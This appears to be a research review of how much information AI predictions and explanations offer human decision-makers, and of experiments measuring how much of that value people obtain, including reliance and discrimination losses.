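The calculations so far assume a known joint distribution. In practice, an evaluator has a list of past cases, each with its features, prediction, explanation and true state, and treats the frequencies in the list as probabilities. If every signal in the list is unique, as with radiographs, the benchmark is a perfect score even if the images contain nothing useful.

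Grouping similar cases reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose the state is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the true benchmark is 50 per cent. If the evaluator picks the more common state in each group and scores that choice on the same cases, the apparent accuracy will average 75 per cent with groups of two, 62 per cent with groups of ten and 54 per cent with groups of a hundred.

In *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, Rice (2026) calculated the exact size of a similar error for normally distributed financial data. In the model, a signal's value to an investor is proportional to its mutual information with asset payoffs, which measures how much the signal reveals about them. The expected overestimate depends only on the numbers of variables and observations, and adding uninformative variables increases it. A data vendor could therefore inflate the measured value of a product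 by padding it with such variables. As a check, Rice took real returns for two groups of industries and broke any genuine link between the groups by shifting the data in time. The uncorrected estimate still averaged 0.0653, close to the 0.0660 the theory predicts for pure noise, and the corrected one averaged −0.0007.

That correction depends on the normal distribution. For images and text, Guo and colleagues rely on clustering and held-out data:

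1. Split the cases at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Sort the explanations into clusters. Among the cases that share an explanation cluster and a prediction, sort the features into finer clusters, and treat each of these as one signal.
3. Use the training cases to estimate the probability of each state in every cluster, and choose the best action for it.
4. Compare the average payoff of these actions on the training cases with their payoff on the test cases. If the training payoff is higher by 0.01 or more, reject the clusters as overfitted.
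5. Repeat with different numbers of clusters, and keep the version with the highest payoff among those that pass.

The no-gain result requires the prediction and the clustered explanation to be garblings of the clustered features, and the nesting in step 2 ensures that they are. For the same reason, a study that compares several explanations has to cluster them all together.

The benchmark can still be too low or too high. Coarse clusters discard information, which lowers it, while picking the best of many attempts based partly on the training cases raises it somewhat.

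People who see the original signals may outperform a benchmark calculated from clusters, so Guo and colleagues recommend showing participants the clustered signals instead, for example a composite made by superimposing the images in a cluster. The AI and the explanation method must also use the clustered signals. This makes the comparison valid but the task less realistic, because radiologists don't diagnose from composites. Researchers reanalyzing an old experiment can't make this change, because the participants have already seen the original signals.

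The companion paper uses a different estimator, which trains a model to predict the probability of the state from the signals, takes the best action under each prediction, and averages the payoffs. The results depend on the model. For one set of chest X-rays, under a squared-distance score, the estimated value was 0.086 with linear regression, 0.108 with gradient boosting and 0.076 with a neural network. The neural network had the best predictive score but the lowest estimated value. That could not happen if all three estimates had used the same baseline and patients, so prediction quality alone does not explain the differences.

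Guo and colleagues favour the estimator with the smallest calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. They prove that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, recalibrating the predictions could raise the estimate by at most twice this error. Gradient boosting has a calibration error of 0.026, so the limit is 0.052, about half the estimate.

The bound is often loose. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who predicts 40 per cent when the true frequency is 20 per cent, and 60 per cent when it is 80. The calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing from this error, because each prediction is on the correct side of 50 per cent. A well-calibrated estimator can also miss the information in the signals. A model that gave every patient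 the average probability would be perfectly calibrated but would estimate the value of any signal as zero.

### When the payoffs are uncertain

All these values depend on the scoring rule, and evaluators may not know the right one. Doctors, for instance, weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the value under a family of scoring rules, called V-shaped.

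A V-shaped rule represents a choice between two actions, such as treating and not treating, with a threshold μ at which they are equally good. For a threshold of one half or less, the rule pays

1/2 + (θ − μ) / (2(1 − μ)) if the reported probability is above μ

1/2 − (θ − μ) / (2(1 − μ)) if it is at or below μ

where θ is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if not. An agent who believes the probability is q therefore expects, at best,

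1/2 + |q − μ| / (2(1 − μ))

This forms a V when plotted against q, with its lowest point at μ, where the agent is least sure what to do. For thresholds above one half, the rule is the mirror image, with 2μ in the denominator. At μ = 0.5, the rule is accuracy.

These V-shaped rules cover every decision problem with two states. Any such problem converts into a proper scoring rule, and *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that the conversion preserves the value of every signal. According to *U-Calibration* (2023), any bounded scoring rule for two states is a positively weighted sum of V-shaped rules, apart from a possible linear term. So if one signal has at least as high a benchmark as another at every threshold, it is at least as good in every two-state decision problem.

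*Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes Schervish's interpretation of this result, in which a proper scoring rule is equivalent to a collection of future yes-or-no decisions with different thresholds. The curvature of the rule's expected score determines how much weight each threshold receives. For the squared-distance score the curvature is constant, so all thresholds count equally. This score is therefore a reasonable choice for an evaluator who doesn't know which decisions a prediction will serve, while a hospital that treats at a known threshold should evaluate predictions at that threshold.

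For the worst case, Guo and colleagues take the lowest theoretic value over all thresholds from 0 to 1. That minimum is always zero, because at a threshold of 0, treating everyone is optimal whatever the tests show. The calculation becomes useful if the evaluator considers only thresholds that someone might hold. In the diagnosis example, the two tests are worth 0.071 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.167 at 0.6. The tests are therefore worth at least 0.071 to a hospital that can agree only on a range from 0.3 to 0.6.

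This restriction is unnecessary when comparing two signals. The first test does better than the AI's prediction at a threshold of 0.5 but worse at one sixth, the threshold in the earlier example where a missed case was five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Checking the whole range of thresholds would show that which signal is better depends on the payoffs.

### A demonstration with chest X-rays

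Guo and colleagues tested their measures on chest radiographs from a large Boston hospital. The state was whether the patient had cardiac dysfunction, which they inferred from two blood tests, troponin and NT-proBNP, using age-dependent cut-offs. The hypothetical decision was whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 otherwise, and forgoing it scored a fixed amount either way. A computer vision model predicted the disease from the image. Guo and colleagues compared feature weights from LIME and SHAP with example-based explanations.

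The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so the images contained enough information for an explanation to be worth trying. The example-based explanations contained more of this information on their own than LIME or SHAP did.

The complementary value was also about 0.12, but the explanations alone contributed little of it. Most of the information missing from the human decisions was still in the images. To add much value, explanations of these kinds would therefore have to help doctors read the radiograph better, since doctors would learn little from the explanation alone. The human decisions added information to every explanation.

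Guo and colleagues derived these "human" decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports, rather than by collecting doctors' decisions about biopsies. The rule used eight labels for findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. Radiologists had written the reports to describe images, and converting them to labels and then to a yes-or-no decision may have lost much of what the radiologists noticed. The procedure therefore probably understates what radiologists know, and so overstates what an explanation could add for them. The theoretic and complementary values are both near 0.12, so the derived decisions can have been worth little more than the baseline. That may be due to the rule as much as to the radiologists.

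The companion paper compared five image models on the same hospital's data, again using labels from reports in place of human decisions. Under the squared-distance score, every model added at least 20 per cent of the total available information value to what those decisions contained, and the decisions also added information to every model. VisionTransformer added slightly more than the others. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison under V-shaped rules with thresholds 0.01 apart, and at every threshold VisionTransformer added the most to the human decisions and Inception v3 the least. For these patients, a hospital could therefore choose a model without first deciding how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm.

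## How much of that worth people obtain

Few experiments on AI advice calculate a benchmark. Most compare people who have an AI's help with people or AI systems working alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, reported in 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues mistakenly cite 370 as the number of studies. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

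A rational agent would never fall short in this way, because it can always follow the better of the two. In the average experiment, people therefore performed below even the baseline that reliance studies use. The pooled figures don't show what share of the possible gain people obtained, because it is unknown how far the rational-agent benchmark was above that baseline.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate in each. People classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, below the AI's own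 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

Explanations made no significant difference to the pooled results. That finding comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and the effects varied widely, so some explanations may still have helped in some tasks. The AI systems involved are also more than three years old.

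Participants may have had too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and recorded whether people received feedback, meaning they found out the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback, and only ten of the papers included any condition with feedback. When people saw explanations without feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). When they had both explanations and feedback, they did better by an estimated 0.30, but that estimate comes from 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

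Feedback would plausibly help people, because they have to learn how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, which a rational agent knows from the start. But none of the experiments varied feedback, and those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. The gain of 0.30 is measured against people or AI working alone, so it does not show that the people who saw explanations would have done worse without them.

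### Highlighted words and random ones

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw an explanation, in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. The data set had 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half invented by paid crowd workers. A simple model that weighted individual words classified 87 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Each experimental group had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a small bonus for every right answer.

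| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
| AI's prediction | 61.9 |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| Prediction and heatmap of ten influential words | 72.5 |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is 87 per cent accurate | 74.6 |

Another group saw the prediction with ten random words highlighted. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues estimated the behavioural value at 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) for the real heatmap, 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) for the similar reviews and 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) for the random heatmap.

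These gains are small compared with what the task allowed. If half the test reviews were fake, the baseline was 0.50. The benchmark was at least 0.87, the AI's own accuracy, so the theoretic value lay between 0.37 and 0.50. With the real heatmap, people therefore gained between 20 and 27 per cent of that value. According to Guo and colleagues, the real heatmaps and the similar reviews each contained 40 to 50 per cent of the theoretic value on their own. This estimate is approximate because the original data do not record which explanations people saw, so Guo and colleagues had to regenerate them. The accuracy gains do not depend on the regenerated explanations.

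The random heatmap produced a gain about 70 per cent as large as the real heatmap's. This is puzzling, because its ten random words add no information to the review and draw attention to revealing words only by chance.

The likeliest reason is that any highlighting made people follow the AI more often. With the real heatmap they agreed with 78.7 per cent of its predictions, and with the random one 73.4 per cent. Suppose people had agreed with 78.7 per cent of the predictions regardless of whether they were right. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so their accuracy would have been

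0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

Their actual accuracy was 0.725, so nearly all of it can come from how often they agreed, and very little from choosing the right cases. The same calculation accounts for the advantage of real over random highlights, since an extra 5.3 points of agreement would raise accuracy by 3.9 points, more than the three-point gap in the reanalysis.

Lai and Tan interpret the difference in agreement as evidence that people found useful information in the real heatmap, beyond a placebo effect. But the information may have made the AI more convincing without helping people detect its mistakes. Participants in every group agreed with correct predictions somewhat more often than with wrong ones, but that difference was statistically significant with the random heatmap and not with the real one.

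Other results from the experiment also suggest persuasion. The statement that the AI was 87 per cent accurate was the same for every review, yet it raised participants' accuracy more than any explanation of an individual review did. Lai and Tan also told some participants, falsely, that the AI was 50 per cent accurate. Yes-or-no advice that is right half the time is useless when half the reviews are fake, but these participants followed the AI more often than those told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the AI was correct "5 out of 10 times".

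Even a large accuracy gain is weak evidence that people have extracted information from an explanation. When the AI is right 87 per cent of the time and people are close to guessing, anything that makes them defer to it will improve their score. Deferring more would lower their score if the AI were less accurate than they were. A group that sees a meaningless explanation can help researchers distinguish greater deference from use of the explanation's information, but few include one.

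### Explanations that add little to what people know

Deferring more to the AI should help much less when the AI is no better than its users. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) created this situation in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive. The researchers chose 50 clear-cut reviews for each product. The AI classified 42 of each 50 correctly (84 per cent), while people in pilot studies had scored 87 per cent on the beer reviews and 85 per cent on the book reviews. About 100 people took part in each condition, and they learned the right answer after every review. They earned extra bonuses for exceeding 90 and 95 per cent accuracy, which nobody could do by always following the AI.

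Everyone with AI help saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted words that supported the predicted answer, some saw highlighted words for both answers, and some saw an adaptive version that highlighted words for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. In one condition, a researcher had picked the phrases by hand.

On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, so the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. When people also saw the words that supported the predicted answer, they scored 88 per cent. No explanation improved significantly on showing confidence alone for either product. The same was true in a third task, which used 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test with explanations that the researchers had written.

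In this experiment, people who received both feedback and explanations did better with the AI than people or the AI did alone, as in the favourable group that Berger and colleagues identified. But people who received feedback without explanations did just as well, so the explanations do not account for the improvement.

In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, the behavioural values of the four kinds of explanation were between −0.02 and 0.01. The clearest effect was a loss of two points on beer reviews when the screen highlighted words for both answers. Some explanations were informative in themselves. For book reviews, the words supporting the predicted answer contained about half of the theoretic value. But the explanations added almost nothing to the information already in people's own decisions, though the book-review explanation was a partial exception. Guo and colleagues conclude that an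 evaluator who had calculated these values beforehand would have expected the explanations to fail.

They made this prediction after the results were known, and it may not hold in general. On the hotel reviews, random highlights raised accuracy by seven points, although they add no information to people's decisions either. A simpler reason to expect small effects is that people with the AI's confidence were already right on 89 per cent of the beer reviews, so no explanation could have added more than 11 points.

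The near-zero averages include some gains and some losses. On beer reviews and logic questions, highlighting the case for the AI's answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Marusich and colleagues also found that, in the student and income tasks described earlier, written rationales raised agreement mostly when the AI's predictions were wrong.

### Pointing to information people have not used

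If explanations often repeat what people already know, a better explanation might highlight what is new to them. Guo and colleagues introduced ILIV-SHAP, which is based on this idea, in their companion paper on information complementarities.

Ordinary SHAP divides a prediction among the features of the case. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the output. A feature's weight is its average movement over every possible order. ILIV-SHAP uses the same procedure to divide a different quantity, the payoff that a prediction adds for a rational agent who already knows the person's unaided decision:

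ILIV(v′) = r(v′, A) − r(A)

Here A is the person's decision and v′ is the prediction the agent is given, which may be partial, using only some of the features. Both payoffs, r, are averages over the cases that actually have the AI's full prediction.

The doctor who uses only the second test now has a model that gives the correct probability of the condition for every combination of results. When only the first test is positive, the model gives a probability of 0.7, but the doctor rules the condition out. An agent that knows only her decision estimates the probability at 0.4 and agrees with her, so it is correct for 30 per cent of these patients. Given the model's prediction as well, it diagnoses the condition and is correct for 70 per cent, so the prediction is worth 0.40 for these patients.

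SHAP gives the first test a weight of 0.288 and the second a weight of −0.113. Together, these account for the rise from the average output of 0.525 to 0.7. ILIV-SHAP gives the whole 0.40 to the first test, provided the agent knows which tests each partial prediction is based on. The second test gets zero because the doctor's decision already reveals its result.

Guo and colleagues tried the method on 421 people recruited online in the United States. Each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised the guesses after seeing an AI's estimates. Participants saw six features of every house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the rating of materials and finish. They renamed these "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales so that people would have difficulty interpreting the numbers.

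One AI used all six features, with some noise added to limit its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.30 and 14.51 per cent, but the six-feature AI could add more to people's own guesses. Its complementary value was 4.61 percentage points of error, against 2.00 for the other. Participants saw the estimate alone, with SHAP weights, or with both SHAP weights and highlights on the features that ILIV-SHAP picked out. The table gives the reduction in people's average percentage error, in percentage points.

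| AI | Estimate alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature AI, the highlights increased the reduction by about one point, while SHAP weights alone had no effect. With the four-feature AI, which could add little, people who saw the highlights improved by about a point less than those who didn't.

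Guo and colleagues had also expected the six-feature AI to help more overall. Averaged over the three displays, the six-feature AI reduced errors by 6.24 points and the four-feature AI by 5.96, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the highlights, the four-feature AI helped slightly more. People seem to have benefited from the extra information only when highlights showed them where it was.

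No group saw random highlights, so persuasion could again be part of the explanation, but two results make this less likely than in the hotel experiment. If any highlighting encouraged useful deference, highlights should have helped with the four-feature AI, and they did not. With the six-feature AI, people who saw highlights ended up further from the AI's estimates, on average, than people who saw only SHAP weights.

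The statistical case is weaker than it looks because the published interval for the best group, 6.50 to 7.38, is probably too narrow. The interval matches a calculation that treats the group's 840 guesses as independent, but 70 people made those guesses, and one person's guesses probably resemble each other.

Most of the improvement also had little to do with new information. People using the four-feature AI cut their errors by five to six points, although its complementary value was only 2.00. The complementary value leaves out any gain from correcting a systematic misjudgement, such as overpricing old houses.

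The disguised features also guaranteed that one AI would have something to add. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for tests in real settings, where the person and the AI may each have information the other lacks.

### What people keep of an AI's prediction

People can lose information even when they are given no explanation. In the same paper, Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which 5,524 people estimated the probability that a video was a deepfake, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. Under the squared-distance score, the AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the available information value. People's first judgements contained about 15 per cent, and their revised judgements about 30 per cent.

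The AI's help doubled the information in people's judgements, but copying its number would have kept 65 per cent. The potential was higher still, because people and the AI drew on different evidence. For instance, knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's decisions than to the AI's, while knowing whether someone in the video had dark skin would have added more to the AI's.

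Guo and colleagues found that most such features would have added about as much to people's revised judgements as to their first ones. They take this as a sign that people relied on the AI without processing the information in its predictions. Such reliance can explain only part of the result, since complete reliance would have preserved more than 30 per cent. Many participants must have moved only part of the way towards the AI's number, or ignored it.

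All three percentages are rough. They describe what a rational agent could learn from the judgements, so people's own scores may be lower. But the calculation treats a report of 70 per cent as the same signal whoever makes it, so if people use the scale differently, each person's judgements may contain more information than the pooled figures suggest. The total is also incomplete, because it represents each video only by seven hand-coded features and the judgements of the people and the AI.

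The paper measures gains in people's actual scores using a public data set from Vodrahalli and colleagues. In that study, 1,088 people answered yes-or-no questions on four subjects and stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The table compares the complementary value of the AI's advice with the reduction in people's squared error, and the last column divides that reduction by the complementary value.

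| Task | AI's complementary value | People's gain | Gain as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

People gained between an eighth and a little over a third of what the advice could have added. If anything, these shares are too high, because the complementary value again leaves out what people could have gained by using their own knowledge better. Guo and colleagues argue that the value of the advice predicts how much people gain from it, but four tasks are too few to settle this. Both figures are highest for the art task, but people gained more on cities than on census questions, although the advice was worth more for census questions.

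More recent results are similar. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, a gain of 13 percentage points. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. If that rate held for these questions, people would have gained about 39 points by following every answer. After they read the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8 per cent.

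### Simulated participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-14B as the auditor in the audit described earlier, where the task is to decide whether another language model was trained on toxic comments. The explanations described between one and five of the sparse autoencoder's features.

The information in the explanations increased up to the third feature and then levelled off. With three features, the explanation alone contained about 96 per cent of the theoretic value. The simulated auditor gained nothing from one or two features, 0.02 from three, 0.03 from four and 0.04 from five. It therefore left most of the available information unused, and it kept improving after the information had levelled off. Guo and colleagues suggest training auditors to use the features better. It is unknown whether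 human auditors have the same difficulty.

A simulated participant's accuracy can be far from people's. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied explanations meant to help people tell AI-generated from human-written text. With the initial explanations, a language model playing the participant was right 76.4 per cent of the time, while people were close to chance. People's accuracy reached 55.2 per cent with explanations optimised on the simulated decisions, and 63.8 per cent with explanations optimised on real human decisions.

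A more modest use of simulation is to find out which of several explanations works best. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 models repeat five earlier human studies and checked whether they ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. A model can be wrong about every score and still rank two explanations correctly if its errors on them differ by less than the true gap between people's average scores.

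In one of the studies, healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a classifier. Rankings from 12 of the 14 models correlated positively with the human ranking, but the confidence interval excluded zero for only five. Kenny and colleagues point out that rankings are fragile when the human averages are close together. In the simulated audit, each additional feature changed accuracy by at most two points, so human auditors might not rank the five explanations in the same order.

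## What counts as appropriate reliance, and where people lose

Most researchers who study AI advice want people to rely on it appropriately, but they don't all define this the same way. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two senses. *Outcome-graded reliance* is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's recommendation when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *Strategy-graded reliance* is appropriate if the person accepts the recommendation when the AI's expected performance is better than their own, and rejects it otherwise.

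The two senses conflict whenever a sensible decision turns out badly. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about a diagnosis, and in cases like this the AI is right with probability 0.8 and the doctor with probability 0.2. The doctor's best strategy is to follow the AI every time. The AI will be wrong about one patient in five, but she has no way to tell which one. Under outcome grading, she over-relied on the AI for each of those patients.

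Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply outcome grading until the result is known. By that standard, seeing the best doctor in the world was a mistake if the treatment failed. The verdict can also differ between identical decisions. Suppose two loan applicants have the same details, and the AI makes the same prediction for both. If one repays and the other defaults, then under outcome grading the lender was right to follow the AI for the first and wrong for the second, although she could not have told them apart.

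The strategic standard depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only the two track records should always follow whichever party is right more often, and cannot do better than that party alone. Someone who also knows the features of the case can make exceptions. Experienced photographers, for instance, generally trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it for snow. The recommendation itself can also matter. If an AI rarely gives false alarms, a person can accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones. Fok and Weld think that an explanation rarely adds to this unless it lets the person verify the answer. In a decision problem, each of these kinds of information is a different signal. Following the AI may therefore be appropriate for a doctor who knows only its track record but not for one who has also examined the patient.

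Appropriate reliance in either sense is different from good performance. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. Their AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but both can tell from its explanations exactly when it is right. Each follows it in those cases and otherwise decides alone, so Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 and Blake's to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Fok and Weld present this as a weakness of outcome grading, under which both people score as nearly perfect. Strategy grading does not distinguish them either, because both follow the best strategy available to them.

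### The case for outcome measures

Studies still usually measure appropriate reliance by outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure it. Ten compared only the AI's advice with the final decision, ten used a pair of ratios that also account for the person's first answer, and two classified the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. All of these measures depend on whether the advice was right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give the strictest definition: to complement an AI, people must follow its recommendations if and only if those recommendations are correct.

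The attraction is that an experimenter needs only the right answers and people's decisions, and does not have to estimate how likely the AI was to be right about each case. The two senses also coincide for some tasks. For example, once a person has checked a proposed path through a maze, the probability that it is valid is either 0 or 1.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two ratios. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again.

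relative AI reliance = (switches to the AI's correct answer) / (cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (correct answers kept against wrong advice) / (cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong)

The first answer matters because people may reach the same answer as the AI on their own. Without it, an experimenter cannot distinguish a doctor who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice from one who would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues argue that this difference is important ethically as well as statistically. Their ratios leave out cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. Later experiments, such as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), use the same ratios.

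Schemmer and colleagues partly anticipate the objection about luck. They say that if an AI's errors have no pattern that people can detect, people should always follow the AI when it is more accurate than they are on average, and never when it is less accurate. The ratios are meant for tasks in which many errors have such a pattern, and even there a perfect score of 1 on both is probably unattainable.

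The researchers tested the ratios on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's prediction, and the others also saw influential words highlighted by LIME. The AI was 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews for each person so that it was right about exactly half.

| Measure (per cent) | Prediction only | With highlights |
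|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9 | 56.3 |

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together, because a person who ignores the AI completely has a relative self-reliance of 100 per cent. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who follows the AI in a random 30 per cent of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 30 per cent and a relative self-reliance of about 70 per cent. Only a sum above 100 is evidence that people can tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the relative self-reliance of 71.9 per cent without highlights as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the sum was 101.5, which means people followed 29.6 per cent of the correct advice and 28.1 per cent of the wrong advice.

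With highlights, the sum rose to 108.3, so these participants seem to have chosen slightly better when to follow the AI. They could not have gained by simply following it more often, because it was right only half the time. But the evidence is modest, since the rise in relative AI reliance was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05) and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

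Other explanations seem mainly to change how often people follow the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports higher relative AI reliance with explanations that included examples than with feature-only explanations. Relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation.

An experiment on used cars shows how an outcome measure can improve for this reason alone. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car and was right for 75 per cent of them. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details, and some saw written explanations. The researchers defined appropriate reliance as a correct final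 decision, then used the method of Schoeffer and colleagues to divide decisions by whether the person followed the AI and whether the AI was right.

| What people saw | Followed correct advice (per cent) | Overrode wrong advice (per cent) | Correct decisions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68 | 44 | 61.8 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72 | 36 | 63.1 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72 | 40 | 63.9 |
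| All verdicts, explained | 77 | 35 | 66.9 |

Appropriate reliance, by the researchers' main measure, rose by 5.1 points from the plainest display to the fullest, while the share of cases in which people agreed with the AI rose from 64.9 to 74.1 per cent. When an AI is right three times in four, each extra point of indiscriminate agreement adds half a point of accuracy (0.75 − 0.25), so the 9.2-point rise in agreement accounts for 4.6 of the 5.1 points. Mishra and colleagues likewise conclude that the fuller displays made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to detect.

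Much of the persuasion came from a cue that was unrelated to the AI's accuracy. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether the two separate verdicts agreed or conflicted. Yet when people could see that the separate verdicts agreed, they followed more of the correct advice (80.0 per cent instead of 70.8) and overrode less of the wrong advice (25.0 per cent instead of 37.5), while seeing a conflict made almost no difference.

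Even the best group did eight points worse than a person who always followed the AI would have. Across all groups, people overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of cases, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of these. They could have done better by overriding it less often or in different cases. The four outcome categories do not show how much either change would have helped.

### The reliance level and the two losses

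Counts of over- and under-reliance can suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, and a person follows it in a random 90 of them. On average, she accepts 18 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 right ones, so over-reliance looks like the main problem. But she is right 74 times, and would have been right 80 times by always following the AI. Guo and colleagues point to real experiments with the same contradiction. People did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they followed it too rarely, but most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice.

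In their 2024 paper on reliance, Guo and colleagues resolve this by turning strategy grading into a calculation. They treat the person's unaided answer, y_H, and the AI's answer, y_AI, as two recommendations, and the final decision, a, as a choice between them. The *reliance level* is how often the person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

Cases of agreement do not count, because the final answer then does not show whom the person followed.

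The baseline R∅ is the expected payoff of always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher. The benchmark R is the expected payoff of a rational agent who sees the case and both recommendations and follows whichever recommendation has the higher expected payoff. This agent's reliance level is the *appropriate level*. People over-rely on the AI if their reliance level is higher than this and under-rely on it if their level is lower.

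Guo and colleagues introduce another benchmark, Rᵐ(γ), to measure how much payoff people lose by relying on the AI too often or too rarely. It is the highest expected payoff of a rational agent who must follow the AI at the person's own reliance level but can choose in which cases to do so. The agent ranks the cases where the person and the AI disagree by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the person's, then follows the AI from the top of the list until it reaches the required reliance level.

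If B is the person's actual average payoff, the total shortfall splits into two parts:

R − B = (R − Rᵐ) + (Rᵐ − B)

Dividing each part by the possible gain, Δ = R − R∅, gives the two losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

*Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* from following it in the wrong cases.

For example, suppose a doctor's disagreements with an AI over a yes-or-no diagnosis fall into four equally common groups, in which the AI is right with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Because one of the two must be right, the doctor is right with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Always following the AI gives an accuracy of (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.55, and never following it gives 0.45, so the baseline is the higher figure, 0.55. A rational agent follows the AI only in the first two groups, so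 the appropriate level of reliance is 50 per cent. The benchmark is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.75, and the possible gain over the baseline is 0.20.

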